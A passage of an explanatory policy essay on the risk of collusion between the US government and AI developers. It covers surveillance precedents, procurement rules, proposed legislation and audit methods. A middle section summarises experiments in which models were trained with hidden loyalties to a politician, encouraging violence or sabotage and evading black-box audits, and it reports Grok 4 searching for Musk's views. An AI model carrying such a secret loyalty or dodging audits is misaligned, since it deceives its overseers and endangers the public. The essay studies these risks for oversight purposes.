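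Congress gave the companies that helped the NSA legal immunity in 2008, and a federal appeals court upheld the law in 2011 in a case that combined 33 suits, the Associated Press (2011) reported. Companies that expect such protection have less reason to refuse future requests. Cooperation also continued after the publicity. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden include a reminder to NSA staff visiting AT&T that "This is a partnership, not a contractual relationship", according to Scientific American's *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"*.

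It is less clear whether the government punished companies that refused. Joseph Nacchio, former chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, alleged that the government withdrew a $200 million contract after Qwest declined to join an NSA programme. *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged* (Los Angeles Times) reported that he dated the request to more than six months before the 9/11 attacks and was appealing an insider trading conviction. Henson (2007), in *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations*, reported that newly unsealed court documents refuted his allegations. Anthropic's punishment is much better documented because Hegseth announced it on X.

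Refusal is harder for AI developers than it was for the telephone companies, which knew what they were handing over, so their lawyers could judge whether it was legal. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude Gov to do. A developer in that position could help with something unlawful without ever having the chance to refuse.

### Six tests

These precedents suggest six questions to ask about any tie between a government and an AI developer.

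- Publicity: can outsiders see the terms and the work, or only the announcement?
- Rival suppliers: are there other developers who could supply the same thing, or notice that something was wrong?
- Freedom to refuse: what happens to a company that says no?
- Evidence of exchange: does anything besides timing link a benefit for the company to a benefit for officials?
- Control over the model's behaviour: who decides whom the model obeys and what it refuses, and can anyone else check?
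- Access: do a few officials or executives get abilities that Congress, the courts and rivals lack?

The table rates how much concern each tie raises on each test, based on the public record to early December 2026.

| Test | Inauguration | Stargate | Pentagon awards | Discount deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Low: the committee named its donors, though private conversations stayed private | Low: Trump announced it to reporters, and the press examined the financing | Medium: the Pentagon published the sums but not the prototypes, and xAI's name was missing from its contract lists | Low: GSA published the prices and main terms |
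| Rival suppliers | Low: three rival developers had leaders on the platform | Medium: only OpenAI got the president's endorsement, but rivals could build without it | Low: four developers got equal ceilings | Low: agencies could choose among five developers |
| Freedom to refuse | Unknown: Benioff declined to give, but he also praised the new administration | Low: the partners wanted the project, and Trump compelled nobody | High: refusing new terms in 2026 cost Anthropic far more than its award was worth | Medium: the offers were voluntary, but Trump's 2026 order cut Claude off from civilian agencies too |
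| Evidence of exchange | Medium: donors had decisions pending, but no public document links a gift to a favour | Medium: Trump promised help with electricity and received public credit | Low: Anthropic won the same ceiling although Amodei had backed Harris | Low: developers gave up revenue to win customers, as many software companies do |
| Control over the model's behaviour | None: no model was involved | Low: no public term gave officials a say in OpenAI's training | High: the military could get special versions that outsiders cannot test | Medium: agencies bought standard products, but officials could judge their neutrality under the "woke AI" order |
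| Access | None: attendance gave nobody a better model | Medium: the plan promised OpenAI computing power that few rivals could match | Medium: OpenAI offered custom models and advance information about its products | Low: businesses could buy the same products, and Anthropic left out its best model |

Both high ratings went to the Pentagon awards, which scored well on competition and showed little sign of a corrupt exchange. The inauguration looked worse on television but gave officials no control over any model. The rating for refusal depends on what happened after 2025, because the July awards contained no warning to the companies that the Pentagon might later treat a refusal as a security risk.

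Competition among suppliers justifies a low risk rating only for the threat of a company that wants to control the government. A government seeking unlawful help can go to whichever supplier agrees, as the NSA did. Davidson and colleagues think the danger is significantly higher with a single leading AI project but still serious with several.

Unequal access may also grow for good reasons. OpenAI credits the Daybreak Access programme with improving government defenders' work on software vulnerabilities and malware. Criminals would want the same tools, so developers have to restrict them. As these tools become more powerful, a government that has them can do more things that its critics can't match or examine.

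### Collusion now, or conditions for it later?

Some of the tests cover evidence that collusion is happening, such as an undisclosed exchange or a model secretly altered to serve an official. Others cover conditions that would make collusion easier, namely few rivals, serious consequences for refusing, models that outsiders cannot inspect, and unequal access. These conditions can all exist without anyone acting dishonestly. On the public record, the 2025 ties created some of them, mainly at the Pentagon, but none of the ties is good evidence of collusion.

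That absence of evidence is more reassuring where collusion would probably have been discovered by now. As an illustration, suppose someone initially thought there was a 1% chance that officials and a developer had begun colluding in 2025. If journalists, courts or Congress would have had a 30% chance of finding out by now, the lack of any discovery lowers the estimate only to about 0.7%. If they would have had a 90% chance, the estimate falls to about 0.1%. The lower chance of discovery seems more realistic for classified work, since the NSA's programme stayed out of the newspapers for four years and the Pentagon awards are only 17 months old. The higher chance seems more realistic for GSA's published price lists.

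The limits of the models are a better reason for confidence, because plotters would have gained little from the products on sale in 2025. They might still have wanted to prepare by securing a compliant supplier, so the terms of military contracts matter more than the number of executives at a ceremony.

### What findings would change the ratings

An email tying an inauguration donation to a government decision would raise the exchange rating to high. It would show bribery, but it would suggest collusion only if the favour involved using AI to help someone keep power. The refusal rating is unknown, and evidence that officials had kept a list of companies that didn't give would settle it.

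Stargate's ratings depend on whether OpenAI receives special treatment. Concern would fall if the Energy Department leased federal sites to rival developers on similar terms, and rise if it turned them away without good reason. A private promise to let the White House direct OpenAI's computing power, or influence what its models say, would change the ratings on both control and access.

The Pentagon's rating on refusal would fall if the full D.C. Circuit overturned the remaining designation, or if another developer publicly refused a demand and kept its other federal business. Its rating on control would fall if independent testers with security clearances could examine the military versions of the models and report to Congress. The most serious discovery would be a version that put one official's orders above the law, and that both the official and the developer's leaders knew about. It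 would be collusion if they intended to use it to hold power, even if the Pentagon had bought the model openly.

The discount deals would look worse if a developer changed its model's answers after an official privately complained about them, or if an agency let one company's agents make decisions that legally trained staff used to make, such as whether to open an investigation. The low rating for rival suppliers would be easier to defend if the health department's planned competition gave rivals a real chance to replace Claude.

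### Does the talk of collusion distract from corruption?

Some of the best-documented problems, such as Trump's personal holding of Nvidia shares, can be criticized without any theory about AI. Tad DeHaven, the Cato Institute analyst, told CBS News that even if outsiders manage the president's money, "the appearance of it is problematic enough". He wasn't responding to AI safety researchers, but a critic of their framing could use his point. Someone who concludes that officials and developers aren't plotting to seize power may lose interest in conduct that is wrong anyway.

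DeHaven also objected that the administration had bought its stakes in companies without congressional approval. By contrast, Congress had authorised the programme through which the government took stakes in hundreds of banks during the 2008 financial crisis. Investigators can already pursue such questions using existing documents, but nobody can yet audit a model for loyalties, which researchers have only begun to study.

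A second criticism is that near-zero chatbot prices could let a few developers dominate public services through lawful sales, with no officials conspiring to help them. Truman similarly feared that defence contracts would "make the big men bigger".

The collusion argument also relies on forecasts that benefit the companies, since warnings that AI could soon run an army make their products sound more valuable. Someone who doubts those forecasts will reasonably be more concerned about conflicts of interest and market power than about collusion.

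Still, a corruption investigation would not catch everything the researchers fear. Suppose a future Pentagon held a fair competition for autonomous weapons, published the contract and paid a reasonable price to a company that had never given money to a politician. If the specification required the weapons to obey the president's orders over a court's, the purchase would be dangerous even though an auditor looking for bribes would find nothing wrong.

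## What rules would make collusion harder?

Rules against corruption would not prevent an honest purchase of AI weapons that obeyed the president over a court. Rules that could prevent it would have to cover whom the AI obeys, who may inspect it and how many people control it. Davidson and colleagues proposed such rules in April 2025 and urged developers and governments to adopt them before AI could give plotters much help. They conceded that a powerful leader could remove many of the rules, but still expected them to help because many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up.

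### Developers' rules for their models

A developer can train its model to refuse illegal requests. Davidson and colleagues want models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone evade a developer's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. If officials replaced reluctant staff with such a model, it would refuse illegal orders too.

Some developers already publish rules of this kind, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. The constitution tells Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier or official refusing an order. But it covers only Anthropic's generally available models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so the public can't assume that it governs Claude Gov. OpenAI's July 2026 principles for its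 military work describe what its contracts allow, but not what the model does when an official asks for something the contracts don't allow. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers show the full rules for military models to several outside parties and publish a redacted version.

Refusals are also weak because a model usually sees one request at a time, and many steps towards a seizure of power look like ordinary lobbying or legal research. The paper therefore recommends that developers log requests and review them later for patterns. Anthropic can't do this for Claude Gov because it doesn't see the prompts. Reviewing logs helps only if plotters need many improper answers, and they might need only one from a military system. The executives who approve a model's rules could also be among the plotters.

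### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

An audit for secret loyalties is meant to catch executives who have secretly changed a model's training. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which several teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The teams with access to the model's training data found the objective, but the team that could only chat with the model did not.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested loyalty to a person directly by training three sizes of Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, on about 60,000 invented conversations each. The models learned to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and acting on those views would help one particular politician, and to behave like normal assistants otherwise. In new conversations that met these conditions, the models encouraged violence or sabotage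 about 70% of the time, compared with at most 1% when a different politician stood to benefit.

The researchers then audited the models with five questioning techniques, collecting 30 answers for each.

| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that triggers this loyalty | 0% |
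| The politician it favours | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |

An automated auditing agent did no better at these levels. It could confirm the loyalty more often when it knew both the politician and the trigger, but that left it little to discover. An auditor without that knowledge would have to guess, and testing 100 possible beneficiaries against 50 possible triggers, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations for every new version of a model.

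Looking at the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 conversations from each training set on a five-point scale of concern. When an eighth of the data taught the loyalty, five of the seven top-rated conversations came from that part. When about 3% of the data taught it, one of the three top-rated conversations did. These samples are tiny, and the top rating missed many of the bad conversations, since a sample of 100 from the first set should contain about 12. Still, an auditor needs only one to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could disguise the data.

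In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of problems. They built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could offer ten guesses. It named the right behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts.

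Those rates probably overstate how well auditors would detect loyalties, since some of the behaviours, including flattery, appeared in ordinary conversation. The best tool also helped little on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from examples and been trained most strongly against confessing. Tools that examine a model's internal calculations did worse than the best prompting tools. Both studies used models much weaker than the ones agencies now buy, so they don't show whether better AI would help auditors or plotters more.

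A hidden preference might also arise without anyone planning it. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4, which users found searching for Musk's opinions in July 2025, the month of xAI's Pentagon award. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should align with its company. Users noticed because Grok displayed its searches, but an AI agent working inside a government agency's systems might not show its searches to anyone outside.

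The research suggests that an audit law should guarantee access to training data. California and Illinois enacted audit laws in 2026, and the White House Accord provides for each company to choose an outside auditor. An auditor who looks only for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, could approve a disloyal model. A state can't send inspectors into a classified Pentagon network, and the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws could challenge state audit laws in court.

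Federal buyers have less access to models than Lamerton and Roger had in their experiment. Edwards (2026), in *White House AI Action Plan*, reported that the December 2025 guidance on "woke AI" tells agencies to avoid making suppliers disclose model weights. This protects trade secrets, but it also limits government testers to the questioning methods that found nothing in that experiment.

An audit could use disclosures made under the same guidance, which may require suppliers who resell another company's model to reveal the filters, standing instructions and extra training they have added. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon sent its buyers instructions for applying the policy. These include standard contract language and a form on which officials choose what the supplier must reveal, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon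 issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The Pentagon could add a question about whose instructions the model puts first. However, the White House guidance only encourages agencies to apply it to national security systems, which are exempt.

### Principles for government use

Davidson and colleagues recommend that government AI not serve partisan interests and that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders to military systems could pass through several officers, or need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judge able to block them. Each extra person might refuse or tell others. These checks would slow orders down, so commanders would resist them for missile defence, where seconds matter.

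The main rules for civilian agencies date from 3 April 2025. In a memorandum known as M-25-21, Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Russell Vought is the White House budget director. Agencies must

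- test the system before using it and assess its likely effects;
- have someone in the agency who did not develop the system review that assessment;
- monitor the system and train the people who operate it;
- keep human oversight suited to the risk;
- give people affected by a decision a human review and a chance to appeal.

An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found that the administration had kept several Biden-era structures, including chief AI officers, agency governance boards and public lists of AI uses.

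Human review and appeals would make it harder to replace civil servants quietly. But the memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices, and the Pentagon doesn't have to publish a list of its AI uses. A civilian agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, though the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver.

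Agencies also have some discretion over what counts as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that AI résumé screening is generally not high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the applicant's record, according to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*. That is sensible if officials do the review. An official with 500 applications and a ranked list may not, and a president who wanted a loyal civil service would care a great deal about who controlled that list.

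The biggest weakness is that the executive branch enforces these rules on itself. Vought's memorandum replaced the Biden administration's and could itself be replaced by a later one. It also gives the public no enforceable rights, so anyone harmed when an agency ignores it would have to sue under another law.

### Several suppliers for critical systems

Davidson and colleagues want the Pentagon to build military AI with models from several independent developers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's models could not affect all of it. They warn that hiring several contractors does not provide this protection if they all build on the same model.

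In the companion memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Vought (2025) told agencies to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". Agencies should make sure they can move their data and connect products from different companies, and should check for lock-in when they test a product. They must also bar suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without explicit consent.

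These rules are about price and convenience. An agency can follow them and still run a critical system on one model, as long as it could switch later. They also don't cover intelligence agencies and national security systems, where a disloyal model would do the most damage. By late November 2026 GSA listed chatbots from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI, so there is much more competition for office work than the rules require.

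A rule against collusion would need to be stricter, for example by requiring that models from two developers both approve an autonomous weapon's use of force. That would cost more and could make the weapon fail when it was needed. It would also do little against a president who could choose two compliant suppliers, so Congress or an independent testing body would need some say in the choice.

### Sharing strong models and watching developers

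Davidson and colleagues recommend giving strong models to auditors, a developer's own employees and legislators of all major parties, so that a few people don't have far better AI than everyone else. A congressional committee with a model as good as the president's could use it to examine a legal argument or search thousands of documents for signs of a plot. Anthropic's $1 offer in 2025 included Congress, but not the company's best model.

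Some AI abilities are riskier to share than others. One proposal is to give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems, have several government bodies oversee weapons research, and usually make help with strategy and planning widely available. These categories overlap, since one general-purpose model may be good at all three.

They also want developers to tell outsiders what their strongest models can do, including models used only internally, and how they use their computing power. Since Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule, federal testers have relied on companies' cooperation. The 2026 order asks for access 30 days before a release but doesn't require it. California's SB 53 requires public safety plans and incident reports. Executive branch oversight protects the public from a rogue company but not from a president working with one, so Congress would have to see the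 same information. Congress has had no dedicated technology office since it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

Employees could reveal what formal reports omit. Federal law protects defence contractors' staff who report illegal conduct to Congress or an inspector general, but it excludes disclosures about intelligence agencies' activities. SB 53 protects some developers' staff who report catastrophic dangers, which the law defines largely by deaths and property damage. An employee who discovered a hidden loyalty to a politician in a model might not be protected until it had led to violence. Developers may also replace the employees who would notice wrongdoing with AI, so Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems should alert independent parties when a user asks for help with a coup. A model that did this would sometimes report innocent people, and officials would hesitate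 to use it for secret work.

### The problem of private vetoes

Davidson and colleagues recommended contracts that let both the government and the developer block especially dangerous projects. They thought this was promising because contracts are easier to write than laws are to pass, and they noted that a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. The 2026 dispute showed that this limit may matter little, because Hegseth could exclude Anthropic and buy from a competitor that accepted his terms.

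A limit set by a developer is useful against collusion because the president can't remove it by giving an order, but elected officials object to it for the same reason. The two federal courts that judged Anthropic's punishment disagreed about whether it was legal, and neither had to decide how much power over public policy a developer should have.

One way to reduce the conflict is to limit the veto to unlawful uses. A model that refused to help an official defy a court order would be enforcing a public rule instead of its maker's preference. But it would have to judge which side was right when courts and officials disagreed. This narrower veto also wouldn't cover the surveillance that worried Amodei, much of which may be legal.

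A notification rule would avoid the question of who decides whether a safety limit stays. If the government asked a developer to remove one, the company would have to tell designated congressional committees, in secret if necessary, but could not block the use. Under such a rule, Congress would have learned of the Pentagon's 2025 demand when Anthropic did, without depending on a public dispute. The rule would achieve little if the president's party controlled the committees and ignored the warning.

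GSA's contract terms show how the executive branch would settle the matter. A draft it published in March 2026 would have required suppliers to allow any lawful government use. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that GSA then changed the text in response to requests from some industry groups, and that the final version took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, found that some commenters on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from normal purchasing regulations, which is easier to change than a statute.

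### What Congress could do

A statute would address the objection to private vetoes, because elected legislators would set the limits. Members of Congress have introduced several bills that would cover parts of the problem.

| Bill | Introduced | What it would do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Passed the House in April 2024, but not the Senate | Stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to get | Doesn't limit how AI analyses data the government already holds |
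| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | May 2025 | Protect AI workers who report legal violations or serious dangers | Helps only if a person knows what happened |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Require developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme | Puts a department under the president in charge |
| AI Guardrails Act | March 2026 | Restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous killing | Leaves out other agencies |

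The 2024 bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and the others will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Congress could also amend the 2018 supply-chain law so that openly stated limits on use don't count as a security risk. Or it could require independent audits of military models and have the results sent to committee members from both parties.

Democrats will control both chambers in January, but they could not override a veto without many Republican votes. They would have more leverage over the annual defence and spending bills, which the president needs. Congress could use those bills to bar the Pentagon from spending money on an autonomous weapon until testers outside the department had examined it for hidden loyalties. Such conditions usually last only as long as the funding, so Congress would have to renew them each year.
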